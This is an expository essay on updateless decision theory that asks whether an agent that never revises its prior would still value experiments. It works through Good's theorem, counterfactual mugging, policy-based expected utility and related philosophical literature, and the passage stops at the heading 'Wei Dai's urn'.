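# Would an updateless agent value running experiments?

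## What is an updateless agent, and why might it seem to have no use for experiments?

An updateless agent chooses an overall plan using its initial probabilities and follows it whatever it observes. Its observations determine which part of the plan applies, but they never change the probabilities it used to rank the plans, even when an observation contradicts a possibility it had considered. Updateless decision theory (UDT), the theory behind this kind of agent, grew out of discussions in 2009 on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, where contributors wanted a theory of choice that would avoid several known paradoxes.

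In most accounts of rational choice, the agent uses evidence to rule out some possibilities, then does whatever looks best given those that remain. Experiments are useful to such an agent because they are a deliberate way of ruling out possibilities. An updateless agent never rules out any possibility, so it isn't obvious why it would use any resources on an experiment.

### Worlds, priors and policies

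Ana needs milk on a public holiday. The corner shop may be open or closed. The supermarket, half an hour's walk away, is certainly open. She can phone the corner shop before she sets out, though the staff sometimes don't answer when they are busy.

Three possible worlds matter to her. In the first, the shop is open and someone would pick up the phone if Ana rang (probability 0.4). In the second, the shop is open but nobody would pick up (0.1). In the third, the shop is closed and nobody is there to pick up (0.5). These probabilities are her prior, meaning the ones she assigns before she observes anything. A possible world is a complete way things might be, including how events would respond to what Ana does, so "someone would pick up if Ana rang" is true in the first world whether or not she rings.

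Suppose milk from the corner shop has a utility of 10 for her, milk from the supermarket has a utility of 4 because it is a long walk, and a trip to a closed shop has a utility of 0. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities it might bring, each weighted by its probability.

Ana rings, and nobody answers. If she updates, she replaces her prior with probabilities conditional on what she observed. The silence contradicts the world in which someone picks up, so that world's probability falls to zero. The other two had probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, which she scales up proportionally to 1/6 and 5/6 so that they add to one. The corner shop is now worth 10 × 1/6, or about 1.7, and the supermarket is worth 4, so she walks to the supermarket. An agent that updates and then takes the act with the highest expected utility is an updateful agent. If Ana gives the contradicted world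 no weight in any later decision, she has eliminated it.

An updateless Ana evaluates policies, which are complete rules that assign an action to every observation she might receive. With two possible observations (an answer or silence) and two possible trips, there are four policies, and she evaluates each one using the original probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5. Going to the corner shop whatever happens is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. Going to the corner shop after an answer and to the supermarket after silence is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.4. The other two policies are worth 4 and 2.6. She adopts the policy worth 6.4, and when nobody answers the phone, she follows it and walks to the supermarket.

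Both versions of Ana end up in the same aisle. They will agree whenever nothing in one world depends on what she would do in another, as in much of ordinary life. The case for not updating comes from situations that do have this kind of dependence.

### Wei Dai's proposal

The computer engineer Wei Dai set out the first version of the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). He asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm, S. S has access to its own source code and to a data string, X, which contains all its memories and sensory input. The problem is to decide what output string, Y, S should return.

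Wei Dai asks what would follow if S, given input X, returned output Y instead of another. Some consequences are purely computational. Any program that calls S with input X will receive Y and continue from there. Other consequences are logical. If a program contains different code that always gives the same output as S, that code will also return Y, so the choice of Y determines how this program runs even though it never calls S.

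The physical universe enters as one more program of this kind, one that has S embedded in it. A world program, in other words, is Wei Dai's formal stand-in for a possible world. Since the agent doesn't know which program its universe corresponds to, it needs a list of them, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on, along with preferences about how each should run. In the simplest case, what the agent wants to happen in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another. Its preferences then come down to a probability for each program and a utility function for each program's history, and the expected utility of returning Y is

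EU(Y) = pr(P₁) · u₁(Y) + pr(P₂) · u₂(Y) + pr(P₃) · u₃(Y) + …

where uᵢ(Y) stands for the utility the agent expects from the way Pᵢ would run if S returned Y on input X.

When S receives X, it finds the places in the world programs where its output on X makes a difference. For each candidate output Y, it estimates how the programs would run, and it returns the Y with the highest total. For simplicity, Wei Dai describes this as a brute-force search, but he expects a real system to use a cleverer method. He also leaves two large gaps. The estimates come from a "mathematical intuition subroutine", a placeholder for a theory of how to be uncertain about the results of computations, and he doesn't explain how to translate preferences about the physical world faithfully into preferences about programs.

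The procedure uses two kinds of probability. The estimates of how a program would run must vary with the candidate output Y so that the agent can compare outputs, but the weights pr(Pᵢ) do not vary with Y or X. An observation enters the procedure as the input on which S runs, and no step uses it to revise the weights.

According to Wei Dai, the agent can often "safely ignore" worlds its observations have contradicted, without changing their probabilities. It can ignore a world that never calls S with input X and whose course is logically independent of what S returns on X. Such a world adds the same amount to EU(Y) for every Y, so it doesn't affect which Y has the highest expected utility.

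Ana's call is an example of this cancellation. When she decides what to do after silence, the world in which someone answers adds 0.4 × 10 = 4 to the total whichever shop she chooses. Without that 4, the corner shop scores 0.1 × 10 = 1 and the supermarket scores 0.6 × 4 = 2.4. Dividing both by 0.6, the prior probability of silence, gives the 1.7 and 4 that the updateful Ana found. Updating therefore amounts to dropping a constant and rescaling the rest. Where both of Wei Dai's conditions hold, neither updating nor skipping it does any harm. (In his example with coloured balls in an urn, the updateless procedure reproduces ordinary Bayesian predictions.) But an agent that updates eliminates a world permanently, while an updateless agent can ignore it for one decision and still give it full weight in the next.

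In this 2009 version, S chooses one output for the input it has received, whereas in later versions it chooses the whole policy at once. Both approaches give the same result in the case that made the theory famous.

### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, another LessWrong contributor, devised that case, and Wei Dai made it the first worked example of his theory. A predictor, by custom called Omega, comes to the agent and says that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up heads, and because of that Omega asks for $100. Had it come up tails, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent was disposed to hand over the $100 after heads. As *UDT agents as deontologists* (2010), a LessWrong post on how to picture such an agent, retells the story, Omega is completely honest, can work out what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose, and will change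 nothing else in reality as a result of the agent's answer. (That retelling has the coin the other way up. Heads as the losing side follows Wei Dai.)

By the prior, with utility equal to dollars, the two dispositions compare as follows.

| Disposition | Heads: Omega asks for $100 | Tails: Omega pays those who would have paid | Expected value by the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | −100 | +10,000 | 0.5 × 10,000 − 0.5 × 100 = 4,950 |
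| Refuse when asked | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An updateful agent that has seen heads assigns tails probability zero, so it ignores the $10,000 and compares losing $100 with losing nothing. It refuses to pay. Because Omega foresees this refusal, the agent would have received nothing after tails either, and its average payoff over both results is 0.

Wei Dai writes the case as a short program. The agent starts with $100. If the coin shows heads, the program calls S with the input "heads" and deducts $100 if S pays. If the coin shows tails, the program never calls S with that input. Instead, it calls Omega's prediction routine, which works out what S would return on "heads". So the tails world meets the first condition for being ignored but fails the second, because what happens in it depends on the output that S is choosing. An agent that pays finishes with $0 after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average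 of $5,050, while an agent that refuses finishes with $100 either way. The difference is again $4,950.

Omega doesn't have to be infallible. Wei Dai requires only that paying make Omega sufficiently more likely to predict payment. Let p be the chance that Omega predicts payment from an agent that would pay, and q the chance that it predicts payment from one that would refuse. Paying has the higher expected value whenever 0.5 × 10,000 × (p − q) exceeds 0.5 × 100, which means whenever p is more than one percentage point above q.

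Updating works perfectly well for milk, and the reason to give it up here is that an updateful agent disagrees with itself. Before the toss, it would do the sum in the table and choose to be a payer. After seeing heads, it refuses to pay. Its preferences about money haven't changed, but it now gives the tails world no weight, which affects its choice much as a change of goals would. The agent could try to bind itself in advance, but in Nesov's story Omega turns up after the toss, and an agent that has never heard of the offer has had no occasion to promise anything.

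*UDT agents as deontologists* adds an argument from the standpoint of someone who builds an agent and will receive whatever utility its actions bring. The builder knows that Omega might some day toss such a coin. However small the chance, the builder expects to earn more from an agent that pays, provided that an agent with this disposition does no worse in other situations. If the chance is one in a million, the advantage is about half a cent. The builder has to write the program now, so it will contain the probabilities the builder has now. A commenter under Wei Dai's post turned this into a rule for the agent: on input X, return whatever a creator with unlimited time and computing power would have entered for X in a giant table of optimal outputs. Such a table is a policy in the sense given above.

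This doesn't persuade everyone that paying is rational. The agent gives up $100 knowing that it will gain nothing in the world it is in, and *UDT agents as deontologists* concedes that it is hard, on first hearing the story, to imagine what a reasonable agent that paid could be thinking. But we don't need to settle whether paying is rational to ask what an agent that does pay, because it keeps giving weight to the tails world, could gain from experiments.

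### What would the experiment be for?

Before the updateless Ana called the shop, the worlds in which it is open had a combined weight of 0.5 in her decisions. After a minute of unanswered ringing, they still do. The world in which someone answered keeps its weight of 0.4, even though she has just heard the phone go unanswered. Whatever the call did for her, it didn't change these weights, and people usually think changing them is the purpose of such a call.

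*The epistemic value of experiments* (Pruss, 2026) starts from the usual view in philosophy that someone who performs an experiment and will update rationally on the result should expect to gain epistemic utility, a measure of how accurately one's beliefs represent the truth. This particular reason for experimenting depends on updating. It doesn't apply to an agent whose weights stay the same, since the experiment brings them no closer to the truth.

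Pruss gives an exception that bears on what "the value of an experiment" should mean. Suppose your boss has told you to run a dull chemistry experiment. Running it would teach you almost nothing, while refusing would teach you a lot about which swear words your boss knows. Pruss argues that you are really choosing between two experiments, one in chemistry and one in psychology. An agent that declines an experiment still observes things, so the experiment's value has to be relative to what the agent would otherwise have seen and done.

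The challenge to the updateless agent in particular came up in June 2010, in the comments on *UDT agents as deontologists*. The post offered several ways of imagining what the agent is thinking when it pays Omega. In one, all possible worlds are equally real to the agent. In another, the agent believes that only one world is actual but still cares about the others exactly as before. A commenter asked how these two views differed, and whether the actual world's status was "just an XML tag that the agent doesn't care about". If so, the commenter asked, why would the agent keep spending computing time on working out which world has the tag?

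The commenter was writing about computation and did not mention experiments, but the point applies to them too. Working out which world is actual from evidence already in hand takes some processor time. Running an experiment to get more of that evidence requires money, materials and perhaps years. An agent with no reason to do the computation would seem to have even less reason to run the experiment.

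Another commenter in the same discussion objected to the very notion of an actual world, because a decision algorithm can care only about what is accessible in its mind, and the actual world isn't. That would remove the need for the label, but an agent with no concept of an actual world still needs some reason to spend resources on an observation. The post recommends its preferred picture partly as an alternative to thinking of the agent as never changing its belief about which worlds will actually happen. So even some people who liked the theory were uneasy about where learning fits in.

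The challenge assumes that information about which world is actual is useful only to an agent that gives the actual world special weight. An updateful agent does give it special weight, so its case can't test the assumption. For an agent that weighs all the worlds by its prior, we can test the assumption by calculating the value of an experiment. This value is the expected utility of the best policy available with the experiment, minus the expected utility of the best policy available without it, both calculated from the prior. If the value exceeds the utility lost by running the experiment, the updateless agent will run it. This definition doesn't require any world's weight to change, so the agent's refusal to update does not by itself make the value zero.

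Even if an updateless agent would value experiments in this sense, the value it calculates may not capture everything that ruling out worlds was supposed to provide. Ruling out a world helps guide an updateful agent's next act, but it also lets the agent stop thinking about that world and ensures that it never again gives anything up for that world's sake. An updateless agent could place a high value on experiments and still lack these last two benefits. It can watch the coin land heads, check it repeatedly, and still hand over the $100. Someone who thinks that money is wasted will conclude that the agent's calculation omits part of the value of observation, while a defender of the theory will reply that the omitted part was never worth having.

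## How does an experiment raise the expected utility of a policy?

Suppose an updateless agent must choose between two acts, a and b, and isn't sure which of two worlds it is in. In world A, which has a prior probability of 0.6, act a yields a utility of 100 and act b yields 0. In world B, which has a prior probability of 0.4, these utilities are reversed. Before choosing, the agent can run a test, which lowers its utility by 5. The test outputs "A" or "B" and is correct 90% of the time in either world.

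Without the test, the agent can do a, which is worth 0.6 × 100 = 60 under the prior, or b, which is worth 0.4 × 100 = 40. With the test, a policy specifies an act for each reading, so there are four policies.

| Policy | Average payoff in A (weight 0.6) | Average payoff in B (weight 0.4) | Expected utility by the prior | After the cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do a whatever the reading | 100 | 0 | 60 | 55 |
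| Do b whatever the reading | 0 | 100 | 40 | 35 |
| Follow the test | 90 | 90 | 90 | 85 |
| Oppose the test | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |

The best policy with the test is worth 90 before the cost, and the best policy without it is worth 60, so the experiment is worth 30. Since the test costs 5, the agent runs it and expects a net gain of 25.

Every row weights world A at 0.6 and world B at 0.4. If the reading is "B", the agent does b but keeps the same weights. The test raises expected utility because it lets the agent usually do a in world A and b in world B, instead of having to do the same thing in both.

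(Strictly, a possible world settles everything, including what the test would show. "World A" is then shorthand for a world of weight 0.54 in which the reading would be right and another of weight 0.06 in which it would be wrong, while world B splits into 0.36 and 0.04. Following the test pays 100 in the worlds weighted 0.54 and 0.36, which again comes to 90.)

### Why a free result cannot lower the best policy's value

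Two of the four policies ignore the reading, so before subtracting the experiment's cost, they are worth the same as a and b alone. In general, n acts and m possible results give nᵐ policies, n of which ignore the result. A free experiment therefore adds options without removing any, so the best option is at least as good as it was without the experiment.

In *Don't Look Now*, the philosophers Ahmed and Salow base a principle on this observation. The principle, which they call Conditionality, is that a rational agent will make its action depend on the true answer to any question whenever it can do so freely. The proof requires only that the agent ranks its options consistently, not that it maximises expected utility.

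Conditionality doesn't require the agent to learn anything either. Ahmed and Salow imagine someone who places a bet through a computer that can detect what a coin is made of. The bettor can't observe the material and may never find out what it is, but can program the computer to choose the bet based on it, and has good reason to do so. An updateless agent that adopts a policy is in much the same position, because the policy makes its actions depend on the world even though the probabilities it uses to choose the policy don't.

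To see how much the agent gains, write π for a policy and π(e) for the act it assigns to result e. The policy's expected utility is

EU(π) = Σᵢ P(wᵢ) Σₑ P(e|wᵢ) U(π(e), wᵢ) = Σₑ [ Σᵢ P(wᵢ) P(e|wᵢ) U(π(e), wᵢ) ]

where wᵢ ranges over the worlds and P(e|wᵢ) is the probability of result e in world wᵢ. The second form collects the terms by result. Each square bracket depends only on the act that the policy assigns to that one result, so the agent finds the best policy by choosing the best act x for each bracket separately. A policy that ignores the result has to use the same x in every bracket. Since the probabilities of the results add up to one in each world, such a policy is worth Σᵢ P(wᵢ) U(x, wᵢ), the same as doing x without the experiment. Hence

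Σₑ maxₓ Σᵢ P(wᵢ) P(e|wᵢ) U(x, wᵢ) ≥ maxₓ Σᵢ P(wᵢ) U(x, wᵢ).

In the example, the bracket for reading "A" is 54 if the agent does a and 4 if it does b. The bracket for reading "B" is 6 for a and 36 for b. Choosing the better act for each reading gives 54 + 36 = 90. Using the same act for both readings gives 54 + 6 = 60 for a or 4 + 36 = 40 for b.

Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. A government wants the highest total net income and can either impose one tax regime on the whole United States or pick the best regime for each State. Picking State by State yields at least as much net income in every State as any uniform regime, so it yields at least as much in total. In this analogy, citizens are worlds and States are experimental results. The government can choose the best regime for Alabama while still counting Wyoming's citizens in the national total.

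The formula assumes that the payoff in a world depends only on the act the agent performs there. This assumption fails in counterfactual mugging, because what the agent receives after tails depends on what it would do after heads. The bracketed terms then can't be maximised separately. The argument from the larger set of options still works, because it is about whole policies.

### When the result is worth its cost

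The inequality is strict when no single act is best after every possible result. If one act is best whatever the result, the agent can do that act without running the experiment.

Let q be the accuracy of the test. After a reading of "B", act a contributes 60 × (1 − q) to expected utility and act b contributes 40 × q, so b is the better response only if q is above 0.6. Following the test gives an expected utility of 100 × q, which exceeds the 60 available without the test if q is above 0.6. Running the test reduces utility by 5, so it raises expected utility overall only if q is above 0.65.

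| Accuracy | Best use of the reading | Value of the test | Gain after the cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Oppose it | 30 | 25 |
| 50% | Ignore it | 0 | −5 |
| 60% | Ignore or follow it | 0 | −5 |
| 65% | Follow it | 5 | 0 |
| 90% | Follow it | 30 | 25 |
| 100% | Follow it | 40 | 35 |

A test that is usually wrong is as useful as one that is usually right, provided the agent knows which kind it has. The third column also shows the most the agent would pay for each test. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of lecture slides from a summer school on probability, defines the value of an experiment as the most one would pay to run it before deciding. Even a perfect test is worth only 40 here, because the agent would have got 60 without it.

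This value can differ sharply from the amount of information in the result. In an example from Pruss, a person has a 3/4 chance of bending down to see which way up a coin is lying. Looking yields about 1.4 bits, one about the coin and the rest about the person's own habits. Not looking yields 2 bits, all about the person's habits. (Pruss's text gives 4, but −log₂(1/4) is 2.) Someone who chose whichever option yields more bits would therefore not look. In terms of expected utility, information about the coin or the person's habits has value only if the person would act differently depending on what they learned.

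### Good's theorem

Philosophers usually credit the inequality to the statistician I. J. Good, who published a three-page note on it in 1967. He was answering A. J. Ayer, who had raised a difficulty for the view that probability is a logical relation between a hypothesis and evidence. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, retells Ayer's example of a racehorse called Eclipse. Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride, and another given that fact and many others about the race. Each probability is correct relative to its evidence, so it isn't clear why a gambler should prefer to use the second when betting.

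Good's answer was that a decision made with more evidence has at least as high an expected utility, so long as the evidence is free. His agent is updateful, so after result e it chooses by the probabilities P(wᵢ|e). Before the experiment, it doesn't know which result it will get, so it averages over them:

Σₑ P(e) maxₓ Σᵢ P(wᵢ|e) U(x, wᵢ).

In the running example, the reading is "A" with probability 0.54 + 0.04 = 0.58. Given that reading, world A has probability 0.54/0.58, or about 0.93, and act a is worth about 93.1. The reading is "B" with probability 0.42. Given that reading, world B has probability of about 0.86, and act b is worth about 85.7. The weighted average is 0.58 × 93.1 + 0.42 × 85.7, which is 90 again.

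The next step in Good's proof explains the match. By Bayes's theorem, P(e) × P(wᵢ|e) equals P(wᵢ) × P(e|wᵢ). Substituting this turns the average into Σₑ maxₓ Σᵢ P(wᵢ) P(e|wᵢ) U(x, wᵢ), which is the left side of the inequality derived above. Good's theorem is about an agent that updates, but the updated probabilities cancel before he compares anything, so the inequality that proves the theorem contains only prior weights. This cancellation also helps to explain why updating and not updating so often select the same acts.

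Torsell describes the inequality as strict unless the set of best acts is the same for every result, which slightly overstates how often experiments help. At an accuracy of 60%, only a is best after "A", while a and b tie for best after "B". The two sets differ, but the test still doesn't raise expected utility, because a is a best act after either result.

Good also dealt with evidence that the agent already has. He treated consulting one's own records as another observation, worth making if it uses almost no resources. By the same reasoning, an updateless agent has a motive to use some processor time on stored data if its policy makes its acts depend on what it finds there.

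Others made similar arguments before Good. Frank Ramsey sketched a version in the 1920s in a two-page note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (1990), and Torsell finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Warsaw logician Janina Hosiasson. Leonard Savage proved another version in 1954, in the book from which Good took his theory of choice.

### What the proof assumes

Skyrms sets out Good's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. One is Savage's theory, which separates acts from states of the world and weights each state by a probability that doesn't depend on the act.

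Good also assumed that the experiment doesn't change the state or the available acts. Skyrms illustrates how this can fail with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry. Costello checks that the match is dry by lighting it, which uses it up before it is needed.

The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best act. Skyrms describes a prisoner whose captor is about to insert a "mindworm" that will make him update on the opposite of whatever the experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who updates perfectly but then picks the worst act. An updateless agent needn't expect to update, but it must expect to carry out its policy. If it expected to behave like the compulsive loser, it would be in the bottom row of the first table, with 5 after costs, and would do better to skip the test and take its 60.

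Ahmed and Salow point out a further assumption, that the possible results are mutually exclusive and exhaustive and that the agent can tell which one it got. For an agent that updates, this is a substantive claim about perception. For an agent that adopts policies, they argue that the conditions must be exclusive and exhaustive because of what a conditional act is. For example, an agent told to buy a car if it is Japanese and not to buy it if it has four-wheel drive can't obey when the car is a Toyota Land Cruiser, which meets both conditions.

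### How far the theorem extends

Skyrms asks how many of these assumptions the theorem can do without, and his method is easiest to follow on a graph. The horizontal axis is p, the probability of world A, and the vertical axis is the expected utility of the best single act. In the running example, this utility is 100 times the larger of p and 1 − p, so the graph is a V with its lowest point at p = 0.5. At the prior of 0.6, the height is 60. The test moves an updateful agent's probability to either about 0.93 or about 0.14, where the heights are about 93 and 86. Their average, weighted by the probability of each result, is 90. A curve of this shape is convex, meaning that the average height of two points on it is never below its height at the average of the two points. Ramsey drew a smooth version of the curve and, as in the running example, allowed for an experiment whose result bears on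 the question but doesn't settle it.

This reasoning requires the agent's current probability to equal the average of the probabilities it expects to have later, however those later probabilities come about. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved the theorem for uncertain evidence, which makes a proposition more probable without making it certain. For example, a glimpse of a cloth in bad light might make it more probable that the cloth is green. So even an updateful agent can benefit from an observation that doesn't rule out any possibility.

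Skyrms drops every restriction on the source of the change in belief, which might be an inarticulate hunch or an hour's thought. He keeps one requirement, called condition M. Roughly, your present probability for a claim, given that your later probability for it will be 0.8, should also be 0.8. Anyone who meets this condition regards the coming change as learning. Ulysses doesn't meet it, because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe but doesn't regard his being convinced as evidence that they are.

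The test raises the updateless agent's expected utility from 60 to 90, even though its probability for A stays at 0.6 whatever the reading. The V alone could suggest that the agent gains nothing, because it shows only the value of the best single act, and the test makes other policies available. Following the test is worth 90 whatever the probability of A, so it appears on the graph as a horizontal line at 90. The value of the test is the distance from the V up to this line, which is 30 at 0.6. The line meets the V at 0.1 and 0.9, so an agent with a prior outside that range would have no use for the reading, and one with a prior outside the range from 0.15 to 0.85 wouldn't give up 5 units of utility for it.

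Skyrms also considers decision theories other than Savage's, arguing that the theorem holds in causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about, but fails in evidential decision theory, which evaluates an act by how good the news that one had done it would be. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, a blog post, calls his argument for the causal version "hand-wavy" and doubts that it works. The post reconstructs the proof using several assumptions and two explicit conditions: the chance of each answer must not depend on the decision to look, and an act must bring the same utility whether or not the agent has found out the answer.

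### Experiments that change what they measure

Both conditions are easiest to satisfy when the agent only observes something that is already there. In *Extending Good's Theorem to experiments and not just observations*, Pruss (2026) compares two offers to someone who will soon bet on a coin that may be fair or double-headed. One is to tell the bettor how the previous toss landed, and the other is to toss the coin once more and announce the result. Good's theorem covers the first offer but doesn't directly cover the second, because the extra toss happens only if the bettor accepts.

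This difference can matter even when the experiment costs nothing. Suppose you can bet tomorrow that a car has more than ten gallons of petrol in its tank. You could start the engine and read the gauge, but that burns some of the petrol, and Pruss points out that it is easy to choose numbers for which the damage to the bet outweighs the value of the information. In an even simpler case from SIPTA's slides, one act pays 1 in a world with probability 0.75, another pays 1 otherwise, and the observation is irrelevant to which world obtains. If deciding to observe lowers that probability to 0.60, the agent's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.60 and it learns nothing useful.

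These experiments make some of the old options worse. "Start the engine, ignore the gauge and bet" is worth less than "bet", so the larger set of policies no longer contains an equally good version of every policy in the smaller one. The experiment's value, defined as before, can therefore be negative. An updateless agent needs no special rule for this, because the worlds in its prior already include the effect of starting the engine on the petrol.

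Pruss wants a condition that rules such cases out. Requiring each bet to have the same expected utility whether or not the experiment takes place would be too strict, because it would also rule out harmless experiments, such as looking at a coin that has already landed. Suppose one bet pays a dollar on heads and another pays a dollar on tails. If you choose without looking, either bet is worth 50 cents. If you look first, whichever bet you choose is worth almost a dollar, because you will choose the one that matches what you saw.

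Comparing the bets separately for each result solves the problem for a coin that has already landed, since it shows heads or tails whether or not anyone looks. But Pruss thinks there is no fact about how an extra toss that never takes place would have landed. He rejects Molinism, the doctrine that there are such facts about undetermined events. On his view, if a test's reading is a matter of chance, it would be a mistake to split world A into a part where the unused test would have been right and a part where it would have been wrong. The policy inequality doesn't depend on this split, because P(e|wᵢ) can be the chance of the reading if the agent runs the test.

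His solution is to separate performing the experiment from learning its result, and to make three assumptions. Performing the experiment without learning the result makes no difference to what any bet is worth. Given a particular result, learning it makes no difference to what any bet is worth. And learning the result doesn't affect the probability of getting it. By the first assumption, not experimenting is exactly as good as experimenting and staying ignorant. By Good's theorem and the other two, experimenting and learning is at least as good as experimenting and staying ignorant. It follows that experimenting and learning is at least as good as not experimenting. (Pruss sets aside cases with predictors.)

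The argument requires that an agent can perform the experiment without learning the result, and Pruss worries that this may not always be possible. If observation is what makes a quantum system take on a definite state, nobody can perform an experiment to determine that state without learning the result. He doesn't know whether the problem is deep or merely technical, but he thinks the latter is more likely.

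The policy formulation suggests a way around this problem. We can imagine an agent that sees the result and does the same thing regardless, rather than one that stays ignorant. The condition would then be that, for every act x, running the experiment and doing x whatever the result is worth as much as doing x without the experiment. If this holds, every old option remains available at its old value, so the argument from the larger set works even in the quantum case.

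This version has a related difficulty. Pruss (2026) notes in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* that the usual reading of the theorem requires an agent that is certain to choose well, since more information can make an imperfect agent's choices worse. In evidential decision theory, an option's value is the expected utility conditional on the agent's choosing it. A perfectly rational agent has no chance of choosing an inferior option, so that option's value is undefined, because an expectation can't be conditioned on an event of probability zero. The policy of ignoring a useful result would have an undefined value for the same reason. Pruss suggests taking the limit of agents that come ever closer to perfection, but he would rather not have to. The formula for EU(π) avoids the problem because it takes the payoff of each act in each world as given,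 however unlikely the agent is to perform the act. An agent that uses the formula must therefore be able to work out what would happen if it followed a policy it is certain to reject.

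## Can that value be counted without eliminating any world?

In the running example, an agent that updates and an agent that doesn't both expect a utility of 90 from following the test. The two agents would also act alike after each reading. Equal totals don't establish this, but a short proof does. The proof also shows the conditions under which an agent can get the full value of an experiment without changing the weight of any world.

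### The same act after every result

Take a policy π and one possible result, e. The policy's expected utility splits into two parts:

EU(π) = Σᵢ P(wᵢ) P(e|wᵢ) U(π(e), wᵢ) + R

The sum covers what happens in each world if the agent gets result e, and R covers what happens after all the other results. Since π(e) appears nowhere in R, the agent can ignore R and look for the act x with the highest value of

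Σᵢ P(wᵢ) P(e|wᵢ) U(x, wᵢ).

Now divide this by P(e), the prior probability of getting the result. By Bayes's theorem, P(wᵢ) P(e|wᵢ) / P(e) equals P(wᵢ|e), so the division gives

Σᵢ P(wᵢ|e) U(x, wᵢ).

This is the posterior expected utility of x, the quantity that an updateful agent maximises after seeing e. Dividing every act's score by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so the same act comes out best. (If the prior gives e a probability of zero, the division is impossible. The updateful agent then has no posterior to act on, and the updateless agent is indifferent, because nothing it might do after e affects any policy's expected utility.)

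In the running example, the reading is "A" with probability 0.58 and "B" with probability 0.42.

| Reading | Act | Score by prior weights | Score divided by the reading's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A" | a | 54 | 93.1 |
| "A" | b | 4 | 6.9 |
| "B" | a | 6 | 14.3 |
| "B" | b | 36 | 85.7 |

An updateless agent compares the scores in the third column, and an updateful agent compares those in the fourth. Both take action a after "A" and action b after "B".

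An updateless agent can respond sensibly to a reading of "B" while still weighting world A at 0.6, because the information enters through P(e|wᵢ). World A contributes to the score for "B" with a factor of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and world B with a factor of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. The ratio of these factors is one to six, the same as the ratio of the updateful agent's posteriors, 0.143 for A and 0.857 for B.

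A bookmaker couldn't tell the agents apart either. Suppose the reading is "B" and the bookmaker sells a ticket that pays 1 in world B, at a price of c. A policy of buying the ticket after "B" has an expected gain under the prior of 0.36 × (1 − c) − 0.06 × c, or 0.36 − 0.42c, which is positive when c is below 0.857. The updateful agent has the same limit. Anyone who inferred the updateless agent's probabilities from its bets would conclude that it had updated.

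### Two ways for the proof to fail

The proof makes two assumptions. The first, which we can call separation, is that what happens in a world depends only on how the agent responds to the input it receives there. The second, additivity, is that a policy's value is a sum over worlds, each with its own weight and utility.

Counterfactual mugging breaks separation. Let e be the observation of heads. The agent never sees heads in the tails world, so the sum for e includes only the heads world. That sum is 0.5 × −100 = −50 for paying and 0 for refusing. Dividing by 0.5 gives −100 and 0, the values an updateful agent compares. But R includes a payment from Omega that depends on what the agent would do after seeing heads. This payment contributes 5,000 to R if the agent's policy is to pay and 0 if its policy is to refuse. The updateless agent therefore can't treat R as a constant, and its entire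 reason for paying comes from R.

Economists study a closely related question using two principles. Suppose someone prefers plan f to plan g before she knows whether a certain event has occurred, and the two plans have the same consequences if it hasn't. Dynamic consistency requires her still to prefer f when she learns that the event has occurred. Consequentialism, as these economists use the word, requires her preferences at that point to depend only on what the plans lead to if the event has occurred. Ghirardato (2002), in *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, derives both expected utility and Bayesian updating from weak axioms about conditional choice, and formally proves how the two relate to dynamic consistency.

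By these definitions, the updateful agent that refuses Omega doesn't violate either principle, which makes it harder to accuse of plain inconsistency. It does change its mind about which disposition is better, but dynamic consistency forbids a change of mind only between plans that differ solely in the branch the agent has reached. Paying and refusing also have different consequences after tails, so the principle doesn't apply to them. The agent that pays does violate consequentialism, because its preference after heads depends on money it would have received after tails.

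Additivity can fail without any predictor. In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Wei Dai gives the agent a utility function over vectors ⟨E₁, E₂, E₃, …⟩, where E₁ is a complete history of the first world program, E₂ of the second, and so on. The weighted sum is only a special case. In general, the agent's preferences about one world can depend on what happens in another.

Wei Dai describes a choice between three boxes in the comments on his post *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (2009). Two are transparent and free, one containing an apple and the other an orange. The third is opaque and costs a penny, and a coin toss has determined which of the two fruits it contains. Someone who maximises expected utility has no reason to choose the opaque box, because its value is the average of an apple's and an orange's, minus a penny, which is less than the value of at least one free box. An updateless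 agent might still choose it if the agent prefers an apple in one world and an orange in the other to the same fruit in both. Wei Dai stipulates that the universe ends as soon as you have eaten the fruit, so a taste for a varied diet can't explain this choice.

This preference violates Independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Wei Dai explains it informally as the idea that your preferences about one world shouldn't depend on what you expect in the others. He believes human preferences satisfy it at least approximately, but he finds this puzzling.

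Suppose we remove the opaque box and let the agent look at the coin before it picks a transparent one. Its utility is 1 if it has different fruits in the two worlds and 0 if it has the same fruit in both. If it doesn't look, it takes the same fruit whichever way the coin landed, for a utility of 0. If it looks, it can take the apple after heads and the orange after tails, for a utility of 1. Looking is therefore worth 1 to this agent, although it would be worth nothing to someone with additive preferences whose liking for apples didn't depend on the coin. But whether the apple is the better choice after heads depends on which fruit the policy assigns to tails, so that question has no answer on its own. An experiment can still have a value when additivity fails, but the agent can't calculate it one result at a time, and there is no posterior expected utility for it to match.

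Wei Dai draws a stronger conclusion from the three boxes, that an agent that picks the opaque one can't be said to have a belief about which of the two worlds is real. He also suspects that Independence fails when the uncertainty is indexical, meaning uncertainty about who or where you are rather than what the world is like. In *Indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*, he writes that the axiom doesn't seem to make sense in such cases. One possible reason is that if a machine makes two copies of you, both of their futures will happen, so what you want for one copy could reasonably depend on what the other gets.

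### Wei Dai's urn

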